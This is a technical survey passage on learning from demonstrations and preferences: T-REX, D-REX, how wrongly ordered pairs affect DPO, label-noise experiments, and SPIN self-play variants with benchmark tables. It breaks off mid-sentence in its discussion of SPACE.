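A learner can also use demonstrations to work out what their authors were trying to achieve, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they did. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with a method called T-REX, which has three steps:

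1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A reward model learns to give higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, using the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of clips.
3. An agent trains by reinforcement learning to maximize that reward.

The reward model can give a high score to behavior that appears in none of the demonstrations. For instance, if better games of Breakout have fewer bricks left, a reward that rises as bricks disappear will be higher for a player who clears more bricks than any demonstrator did.

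The demonstrations for the main Atari tests came from partly trained agents. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Breakout it scored 221 to the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero it scored 0 to the best demonstration's 13,235. When trained on recordings of novice human players, it beat their best score in three of five games.

T-REX also worked when some of the rankings were wrong. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. It beat the demonstrator in five of the eight Atari games when trained on rankings from crowdworkers, who ordered between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game.

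A later method, D-REX, does not need the human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, train an agent to copy the demonstrator and then make it act at random some of the time. They assume that the agent performs worse the more often it acts at random, so they can generate as many ranked examples as they want. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. One of those wins, in Q\*bert, came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The exception was Pong, where the agent averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

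The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement over the demonstrations:

$$J^* - J_{\text{demo}} > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J^*$ is the best achievable total reward and $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrations' average. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained agent's behavior is from the best behavior, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, and $\gamma$, which is below one, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required gap between $J^*$ and $J_{\text{demo}}$. The guarantee therefore needs a very accurate learned reward and a demonstrator who falls well short of the best achievable reward. When the condition fails, an agent may still improve on the demonstrator, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

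*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a rival method, questions whether performance in more complex tasks falls steadily as randomness is added. It also warns that a reward learned in advance may be unreliable if an agent reaches situations that don't appear in the demonstrations.

Both methods are not limited to the demonstrator's quality because their agents maximize a reward and can depart from the demonstrations. SFT and SPIN instead move a model towards the demonstrations wherever the two differ.

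Doing better than the demonstrator in this way depends on rankings that are mostly right. D-REX compares a copy of the demonstrator with deliberately worsened versions of that copy, so its labels are usually reliable. SPIN's labels may be unreliable. In the three-answer example, 84% of the pairs with two different answers are in the wrong order. A reward model trained on those pairs would extrapolate in the wrong direction, and an agent that maximized its reward could perform worse than the demonstrators.

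### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, argue that developers should learn a reward even when they have only unranked demonstrations. Their method looks for a reward $r$ under which the demonstrations are as probable as possible:

$$\max_r \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

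The policy $\pi_r$ maximizes the reward $r$ with a KL penalty, as in the derivation of DPO. Training still maximizes the log-probability of the demonstrations, as in SFT. If the reward can take any value, the maximum comes when $\pi_r$ equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, so the model is still limited to the demonstrator's quality.

The result differs from SFT if the reward has a limited range. In an example from Li and colleagues, three answers start out equally probable and one of them is demonstrated once. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If the reward can only vary between 0 and $\beta$, their method gives that answer 58% and each of the others 21%. A limit like this would preserve some of the advantage of a model that is already better than its demonstrators, but it would also restrict how much a model could learn from better demonstrators.

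The training update raises the probability of the demonstration and lowers that of a model sample. SPIN is a special case in which the model refreshes its samples less often. A seven-billion-parameter model started at an average of 59.48 on six benchmarks and reached 61.02 after two rounds of SPIN. The best version of the new method, which refreshed the samples ten times over the same amount of training, reached 61.03. With a smaller model, the new method's best average was 37.69, compared with 37.35 for one round of SPIN and 37.27 for SFT.

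These results suggest that a model trained with SFT can learn less from its demonstrations than it could, but they don't show a model outperforming its demonstrators. As in the original SPIN experiment, ChatGPT wrote the demonstrations, and it probably wrote better than either model. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but say it isn't clear what the model converges to.

### Training on answers that a program can check

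Reinforcement learning can remove demonstrations from the objective altogether. For many mathematics and programming problems, a program can check the final answer or run the code, and the result of the check serves as the reward. Zeng and colleagues describe a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples several answers to a prompt, and each one's reward is compared with the group's average:

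$$\hat A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. A correct solution gets the same score whether or not a person would have written it.

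DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning of this kind, without SFT. DeepSeek-R1, released alongside it, first trained on a small set of worked solutions, partly to make its reasoning easier to read. Both models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing in pretraining.

This approach changes the objective, and the ceiling argument still holds. In the three-answer example, a model that SFT has brought exactly to the demonstrators' distribution has an average quality of 6.4. If the reward is the true quality of each answer and $\beta = 3$, the best policy under the KL penalty has an average of 7.5. For the model that started at 8.2, the same reward gives an average of 9.2. Learning from demonstrations first doesn't prevent a model from surpassing them later, as long as the later reward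 measures quality.

Zeng and colleagues say that models trained with a reward and reinforcement learning after SFT tend to outperform models trained with SFT alone, partly because they can explore good responses that the SFT data doesn't contain. But these models are then limited by the reward. A program that checks only the final number will accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, and a model that never finds a correct answer gets no training signal, because all its scores are zero.

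## What a wrongly ordered pair teaches the model

A preference pair is wrongly ordered when its rejected response is better than its chosen one. If $r(x,y)$ is the true quality of a response, this means

$$r(x,y_r) > r(x,y_c)$$

Whether a pair meets this condition depends on what counts as quality, such as accuracy or closeness to a particular writer's style.

Some other pairs can also mislead a model or teach it nothing. The table gives examples, with quality out of 10.

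| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Model's usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful pair | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrongly ordered pair | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Tie | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Stale preference | 8 | 6 | 9 |

In a tie, neither order is right. The numbers for the stale preference come from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which points out that a model that usually scores 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen response more likely, even though the label is correct. The definition in *StalePO* also requires the chosen response to still beat the model's answer on a few aspects of quality.

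Random label noise produces wrongly ordered pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models it as a fixed chance, below one half, that any label flips, regardless of what the two responses contain. These errors are spread evenly over the dataset. If a developer always labels the human answer as preferred, the errors instead fall mostly on the worst demonstrations.

The Bradley–Terry model behind DPO already allows for some wrong labels. When judges disagree about similar pairs, DPO can estimate from the mix of labels that the gap in quality is small. But if the demonstration is always labeled as the better answer, the labels are never mixed, and DPO trains the model as if the demonstration were far better.

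### Wrong pairs appear before the model catches up

Suppose the demonstrations have a mean quality of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the model's samples have a standard deviation of 1. If both are normally distributed and independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.8. The share of wrongly ordered pairs is then

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{model}} - 7}{1.8}\right)$$

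where $\mu_{\text{model}}$ is the model's mean quality and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With a model mean of 6.2, 33% of the pairs are wrongly ordered, although the demonstrations are clearly better on average. The share is 50% at a mean of 7 and 71% at a mean of 8.

When the model's answers have a mean quality of 6.2, an answer is better than a demonstration of quality 5 about 88% of the time, but better than one of quality 8.5 only 1% of the time. A few careless writers can therefore account for many of the wrong pairs.

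The two qualities are probably correlated, because some prompts are hard for both people and models. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the 33% to 27% and raise the 71% to 78%.

### The DPO update on a wrong pair

Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each training update:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\; \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}\Big]$$

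Training moves against this gradient, and the weight starts at one half for every pair, right or wrong.

Later in training, the weights can give wrongly ordered pairs more influence than correctly ordered ones. Suppose most pairs are right and the model has learned from them to tell good answers from bad. A correctly ordered pair might then have an implicit reward difference of 2 in favor of the chosen response, and a weight of 0.12. A wrongly ordered pair might have a difference of 2 in favor of the rejected response, and a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. The weight measures only disagreement with the label, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as higher when the implicit reward is wrong. Removing the weight isn't an easy fix, since they found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

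Suppose a model gives a good answer 60% of the time, the demonstrator's weaker answer 5% of the time and other answers the remaining 35%. The training pair marks the demonstrator's answer as preferred and the good answer as rejected. In the simplest kind of model, which stores a separate score for each answer, one DPO update raises the score of the demonstrator's answer and lowers the score of the good answer by the same amount.

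| | Before | After a score change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer (rejected) | 60% | 46% |
| Demonstrator's answer (chosen) | 5% | 10% |
| Other answers | 35% | 44% |

The good answer loses 14 percentage points, and more of that probability goes to the other answers than to the demonstration. Nobody has judged those other answers, so they could be worse than both responses in the pair. A real language model doesn't store a separate score for each answer, so an update on one answer also changes the probability of similar answers, including answers to other prompts.

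A pair also doesn't record why its chosen response won. If the InstructGPT contractor's summary with the wrong figure is the chosen response, the model might learn to be brief, to use the contractor's phrasing or to be careless with numbers. Features that recur across many pairs have the most influence. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the word overlap between the two responses in a pair was about 43% when a stronger model lightly revised the weaker model's answer, but 24% when the stronger model wrote its own from scratch. A demonstration and a model sample are also written separately, so they probably differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

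### How wrong pairs cancel right ones

Suppose every correctly ordered pair moves the model one step towards better answers and every wrongly ordered pair moves it one step back. If a share $p$ of the pairs is wrong, the average movement is

$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

This treats small and large differences in quality as equal. If each step is instead weighted in proportion to the difference, wrongly ordered pairs do less harm as long as the demonstrations are better on average, because the two answers in those pairs then tend to be closer in quality. The table applies both calculations to the earlier example. A value of 1 would mean that every pair is correctly ordered.

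| Model's mean quality | Wrongly ordered pairs | Signal with equal steps | Signal weighted by quality difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 33% | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 71% | −0.42 | −0.60 |

When labels are flipped at random, more data can make up for the weaker signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a form of DPO corrected for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. The limit grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, and the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows by the square of that factor. Compared with clean labels, training needs about 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as much at 40%, and 100 times as much at 45%. At 50%, the labels contain no information about which response is better.

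Their proof assumes that flips are equally likely everywhere, so correct labels remain the majority for every type of prompt. Human-over-model pairs don't guarantee this. If demonstrations are always better on legal questions and always worse on programming, an even mix of the two has 50% wrong pairs and an average signal of zero. Training would still improve the model's legal answers and damage its code. Adding more pairs from the same writers would strengthen both effects.

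### When the two answers are equally good

Unlike a wrongly ordered pair, which pushes the model toward the worse answer, a pair of identical answers doesn't push it at all. In SPIN, when the model's sample matches the dataset's answer exactly, the two log ratios in the loss cancel, so the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Triplets Better Than Pairs*). Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable, because every possible policy then has the same loss.

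Two different answers of equal quality do produce an update. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

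This generalizes the formula for SPIN's destination to any source of rejected responses, and it doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley–Terry model. It includes no measure of quality. The learning signal disappears when the two distributions match, but equal average quality isn't enough. A model that writes as well as its demonstrators but in a different style would move towards their style without getting better.

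### Experiments with flipped labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping some correct ones on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, they trained a small model (770 million parameters) to summarize Reddit posts and to answer questions in a dialogue. They used a larger reward model to define which response was better, so they could set the share of wrong labels exactly. They then measured how often the trained model beat the model they had started from.

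Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The data requirement of Chowdhury and colleagues would suggest this steeper decline. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it made the model worse. Strengthening the KL penalty generally didn't help.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: labels flipped at random, a judge that was less reliable on close pairs, and random errors in the reward model's scores. All three did similar harm at the same noise rate, which suggests that the share of wrong pairs matters more than which pairs are wrong. But none of them favored one source of text over another, as a rule of always preferring human text does.

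Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews. With clean labels, the reviews earned an average reward of 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average was 0.93 after 200 updates, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 1,000.

Other tests vary in how much damage they find:

- *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested DPO on a planning task against answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model. DPO won 83.0% of comparisons with 10% of labels flipped and 79.6% with 30% flipped. Before preference training, the model won 47.7%.
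- *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) measured how often trained models ranked pairs correctly. A variant of DPO that treats labels as less than certain fell from 63.5% with the original labels to 55.3% with 40% flipped, when guessing would give 50%.
- Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared six methods designed for unreliable preferences with ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped, four of the six won only 27% to 39% of comparisons. The other two, which filter or relabel suspect pairs, won 57% and 62%.

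The last result comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a small set of test questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. It still shows that a loss designed to handle noise doesn't necessarily do so. The method of Chowdhury and colleagues, which is backed by the proof, did worst at 27%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested corrections for random flips on simulated preferences generated from known parameters, and measured how closely each method recovered those parameters. Averaged over flip rates, the best methods cut DPO's relative error from 0.63 to below 0.40, mainly by correcting the length of the estimate. They hardly changed the error in its direction. This fits the factor $1-2p$, which shrinks the signal without changing its direction. Errors that depend on who wrote the text can also change the direction, and rescaling wouldn't fix that.

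### How much the chosen response matters

Low-quality demonstrations are a problem even when the pair is ordered correctly. Pan and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on about 42,000 prompts, each with five responses ranked by a reward model. Before DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, was 12.7%.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Score after DPO |
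|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response made a difference of at most 3. In another test, with the chosen responses unchanged, widening the quality gap by using worse rejected responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

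Pan and colleagues also analyze the setup that human-over-model pairs create, where the chosen responses are fixed and the current model keeps generating the rejected ones. They prove that DPO with a small $\beta$ is then close to SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for leaving the reference policy. Because a model's probabilities must sum to one, the updates that lower the probability of its own responses cancel on average when all pairs are weighted equally, leaving the updates that raise the probability of the chosen responses.

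In a test of this prediction, DPO with fresh samples scored 37.6 and SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8. So with fresh samples, wrong pairs harm the model about as much as SFT on answers worse than its own. The cancellation weakens as the samples age and the weights diverge, and it disappears when the model trains for many updates on one batch.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

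In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) focus more on the difference between the two responses in a pair. They argue that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, even though imitating the weak response would make it worse.

A version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses in pairs from weaker models lowered its average to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

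A simpler experiment counted bold section headings. A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per response. The training responses in the runs below had two or three.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three paired with three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |

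DPO pushed the number of headings past the number in the chosen response. When the pairs favored more headings, the model made nearly every word a heading, and when they favored fewer, it used fewer than either response. If the number of headings stands for quality, the last row represents a model trained on wrongly ordered pairs, which ends up worse than its own demonstrations. The formula of Pan and colleagues allows for this because a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power.

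Geng and colleagues ran the closest experiment to training on human-over-model pairs with poor demonstrations. Using 50,000 prompts, they trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama to prefer the three-billion-parameter Llama's answers to its own, and its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. When they reversed the labels, it rose instead to 64.3. The loss is small, perhaps because the two models write similarly and the smaller model's answer is sometimes better. Human text may differ more from the model's own.

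In a larger experiment, a moderate share of wrong labels didn't prevent learning. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a Qwen model half that size, and labeled the larger model's answer as better every time without comparing the two. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of those labels. Training on them raised another model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while training on GPT-4o's own labels raised it to 62.9. Labeling answers by which model wrote them can therefore work well when that model's answers are usually better.

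Training on correctly ordered pairs could still make the model worse. This happened when the preferred answers came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 14 or 32 billion. All of these models were much stronger than the one being trained, and DPO lowered the probability of both responses in the pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good answers.

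Geng and colleagues find little benefit from improving the chosen response beyond the trained model's own level, provided the difference in quality within the pair is large enough. Pan and colleagues think the quality of the chosen response matters more. On both accounts, a pair that wrongly ranks the human's response above the model's should harm training, because the chosen response is worse than the model's and the difference points the wrong way.

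Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a two-class classifier whose accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the true ones. A student is trained to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a less accurate teacher. The student probably improves even if both teachers are worse than it is, because the difference between the teachers points towards the true parameters and their errors are mostly unrelated to the student's. If the student is instead trained to prefer the less accurate teacher's labels, the difference points away from the true parameters.

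In the same setup, the student itself can supply the rejected labels, as in human-over-model training. Suppose the student is 85.6% accurate and learns to prefer the labels of a teacher who is 70.5% accurate and makes unrelated errors. Accuracy first rises to about 86.4%, even though 74% of the pairs where their labels differ are wrongly ordered and the $1-2p$ rule predicts immediate harm. It rises because moving slightly towards the teacher averages out some of the student's own errors. Accuracy then falls to 82.6% halfway to the teacher and to 70.5% when the student matches the teacher. If training continues on the same pairs for as long again, accuracy drops to about 56%, well below the teacher's.

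## What happens to performance over repeated rounds of self-play

Results differ on whether performance keeps rising over repeated rounds of self-play. In the first SPIN experiment, it rose for four rounds, by less each time. In later experiments, some of them on the same data, it peaked after two or three rounds and then declined. Once a model's answers are better than the demonstrations, training it to prefer the demonstrations would make it worse, but other faults in the method could also cause a decline. In most of these experiments, ChatGPT wrote the "demonstrations", so the results provide little evidence about training on human text.

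### Four rounds of shrinking gains

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B, already trained with SFT on UltraChat, and reused 50,000 UltraChat prompts in every round. The model's average score on six tests from a public leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds of self-play. Another pass of SFT over UltraChat, in place of self-play, lowered the average to 57.23.

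More than three-quarters of the gain came from two tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 26.8 to 39.0, and the score on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, rose from 43.7 to 54.9. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 60.9 to 60.0.

Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit, but their settings could also explain the pattern. They cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round and used a higher $\lambda$ in the last round. Both changes restrict how far the model moves, which usually reduces its gains. The final model also had room to improve, since DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 raised its average to 64.05.

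The results of an image version of SPIN are ambiguous in the same way. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three rounds. Its average score on four automatic measures of image quality rose from 7.01 to 7.27 after the first round, 7.40 after the second and 7.41 after the third. The third round used a learning rate 400 times lower than the second, so it could hardly have changed the model much, for better or worse. The images the model was trained to prefer came from other image generators, and a person had already preferred each one to another image, so the labels are more trustworthy than SPIN's usually are.

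### A rerun that peaked in the third round

Wang and colleagues ran SPIN for five rounds as a baseline for their own method, T-SPIN. They used the same starting model and 50,000 UltraChat examples, but ten tests instead of six. Four tests appear in both studies: GSM8K, MMLU, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande. The rows with one decimal place are averages calculated from the published scores.

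| Average score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, six tests | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
| Rerun, ten tests | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Original study, four shared tests | 61.2 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 64.2 | 64.6 | – |
| Rerun, four shared tests | 59.9 | 61.0 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 61.8 |
| Rerun, nine tests without instruction-following | 42.5 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 42.6 |

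The choice of tests doesn't explain the disagreement. On the four shared tests, the original model gained 0.3 points in the fourth round and the rerun lost 1.5.

The ten-test average also doesn't show most of the decline, because scores on one test, IFEval, kept rising. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. Scores on it rose from 2.8 at the start to 14.5 in the third round and 22.9 in the fifth. Without IFEval, the average after five rounds is back where it started. From the third round to the fifth, MMLU fell from 57.7 to 53.6, a harder version of MMLU fell from 28.7 to 26.0, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, fell from 28.4 to 26.2.

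Some of these changes could be due to chance. GPQA has only 448 questions, so a score near 28% has a standard error of about two points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a four-point fall there. Scores also differ widely between laboratories. The same starting model scored 60.9 on MMLU in the original study and 56.9 in the rerun, a larger gap than either study found between the first round and the last.

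Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral-7B, which had not gone through SFT. Its average score was 42.51 before SPIN and 42.60, 42.52, 42.30, 41.30 and 42.32 after successive rounds, so five rounds left the model slightly below its starting score. SFT on the full UltraChat set of 200,000 examples raised the average to 44.17.

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, also reports a decline. When SPIN was tested on the same two models, performance peaked at the iteration the paper numbers 2, then fell. The starting scores for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and IFEval match those in the T-SPIN paper to the second decimal, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent replications.

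### Rejected responses from older models

One difference between the original study and the rerun is the source of the rejected responses. From the second round on, Chen and colleagues trained on samples from the latest model and the previous round's samples. Wang and colleagues describe using only samples from the latest model.

Which earlier models supply the samples seems to matter. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) point out that SPIN's published code mixes samples evenly from the two previous models, although the algorithm in the SPIN paper uses only one. They tested both versions on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B, again with UltraChat. The average score on the six leaderboard tests after each of three rounds was 46.65, 47.19 and 47.60 with mixing, and 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69 without it.

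Neither run was plain SPIN. Alami and colleagues added a second KL penalty, which keeps the model near the one it started from before any self-play. The effect is to replace the reference policy with a blend of the previous round's model and the starting model:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary SPIN. Values below 0.8 kept the model so close to its starting point that it hardly improved, so the reported runs use 0.95. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by a language-model judge, the penalized models did better than ordinary SPIN on humanities and science questions. Drawing rejected responses from all earlier models, not just the last two, also looked promising, but the comparisons are shown only in charts.

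Mixing could help because an older model writes worse answers, so fewer of its samples beat the dataset's answer. It could also help because those worse answers are easier to tell apart from the dataset's, which keeps the training signal stronger. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

### T-SPIN

T-SPIN makes two changes to SPIN. The first adds a third response to each pair, $y_0$, which the starting model wrote before any self-play. Besides preferring the dataset's answer $y$ to the current sample $y'$, the model learns to prefer the current sample to $y_0$. The second change drops the reference policy, so the loss compares log-probabilities directly:

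$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big) + \eta \log \sigma\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$, which here scales the log-probabilities, to 1. They set $\eta$, the weight of the added comparison, to 0 in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and to 0.1 afterwards. Nobody compares $y'$ with $y_0$ either, so the new label rests on the assumption that earlier rounds improved the model.

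They also tested a version with $\eta = 0$ throughout. Like T-SPIN, this version has no reference policy, but it trains only on the pairs that SPIN uses.

| Average on ten tests, Zephyr-7B | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | MMLU after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 | 53.6 |
| No reference policy, $\eta = 0$ | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 | 57.0 |
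| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 | 57.7 |

T-SPIN's score never declined, and after two rounds it had passed the 42.01 that SFT reached with four times as many examples. On Mistral-7B, T-SPIN's score rose in every round, from 42.71 to 45.02.

The middle row is the most useful for explaining SPIN's decline. Its labels follow the same rule, and an identical pair still gives it no signal, but its average levelled off instead of falling and its MMLU score held. Dropping the reference policy seems to have been enough to remove the late decline in this run. The added comparison made the gain faster and larger.

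T-SPIN's steady results may depend on stopping each round early. The pair-counting argument that gives SPIN's destination also applies to the first term of T-SPIN's loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, the exact minimum is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}$$

If the model already matches the dataset, this ratio is the same for every response, so a fully trained round would make gibberish as likely as a good answer. This did not happen in the experiments, presumably because each round ended far from the minimum of its loss, as in SPIN.

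### FormulaSPIN

In Xie's spreadsheet experiment, which didn't use text from ChatGPT, plain SPIN matched the reference formula exactly on 68.5% of test questions after the first round and 71.9% after the second, then fell to 71.1% after the third and 70.6% after the fourth. FormulaSPIN, Xie's modified version, rose from 72.5% after the second round to 74.1% after the third and 74.9% after the fourth.

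Like plain SPIN, FormulaSPIN uses some correct formulas as rejected responses, but it runs each formula first and sorts the pairs. It discards samples that match the reference exactly or fail to run, gives wrong results full weight, and keeps formulas that give the right result in a different form as rejected responses, at a weight between 0 and 0.25:

$$w = 0.25 \times \frac{\text{correct but different}}{\text{correct but different} + \text{wrong result}}$$

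Xie keeps the small penalty to preserve the references' style. The final results show what it costs and what it buys.

| Training | Exact match with reference (%) | Correct result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2 | 81.1 |
| Plain SPIN | 70.6 | 82.4 |
| DPO with checked labels | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight fixed at 0 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight fixed at 0.10 | 72.3 | 85.4 |
| FormulaSPIN, weight from the formula | 74.9 | 87.1 |

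When Xie stopped rejecting correct formulas altogether, the model gave correct results 4.5 points more often than plain SPIN but matched the references about as rarely. Giving those rejections a weight of 0.10 instead made the model match the references 2.2 points more often and give correct results 1.5 points less often. This is some of the best evidence that rejecting good answers does harm, although FormulaSPIN also drops formulas that fail to run, which may explain part of the gain in correctness.

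The last row is harder to explain. Xie attributes it to a weight that starts low and grows as the model improves. But the shares of correct and wrong formulas that Xie reports imply a weight of about 0.13 in the first round and 0.14 in the fourth. A weight that changes so little should behave much like one fixed near 0.13, so it is surprising that the run at 0.10 did so much worse. The paper also gives two different exact-match figures for FormulaSPIN's first round, 68.5% and 70.1%, so differences of a point or two are not very reliable.

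Plain SPIN's round-by-round decline is in exact match, which penalizes a model for replacing a clumsy reference with a better formula. Xie reports only a final figure for how often plain SPIN's formulas give a correct result, and it is 1.3 points higher than SFT's. The formulas may therefore not have got worse after the second round.

The DPO row comes closest to testing the labels themselves. Xie paired each reference with the SFT model's formula, chose the reference if their results differed, and asked GPT-4.1 to choose if they agreed. The model's formula was chosen in 28.8% of the pairs, whereas plain SPIN would have preferred the reference in every pair. One stage of DPO on all the pairs beat four rounds of SPIN on both measures. However, DPO had information from GPT-4.1 that SPIN lacks, and GPT-4.1's choices may not match a user's.

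### Why performance might decline

#### A vanishing signal

Wang and colleagues blame the decline mainly on the model's answers getting closer to the dataset's, since a model trained with SPIN learns nothing from an exact match. In Xie's data, more than 70% of samples were exact matches in every round.

On its own, however, a vanishing signal should make performance level off. Performance could decline only if something else starts to drive training, such as accidental differences between the remaining pairs. Exact matches must also be rare in UltraChat, where answers are often several paragraphs long.

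The method in SPACE removes the flaw by judging each response separately. The model estimates whether a response came from the dataset or from the previous round's model. With equal numbers of both, the loss is

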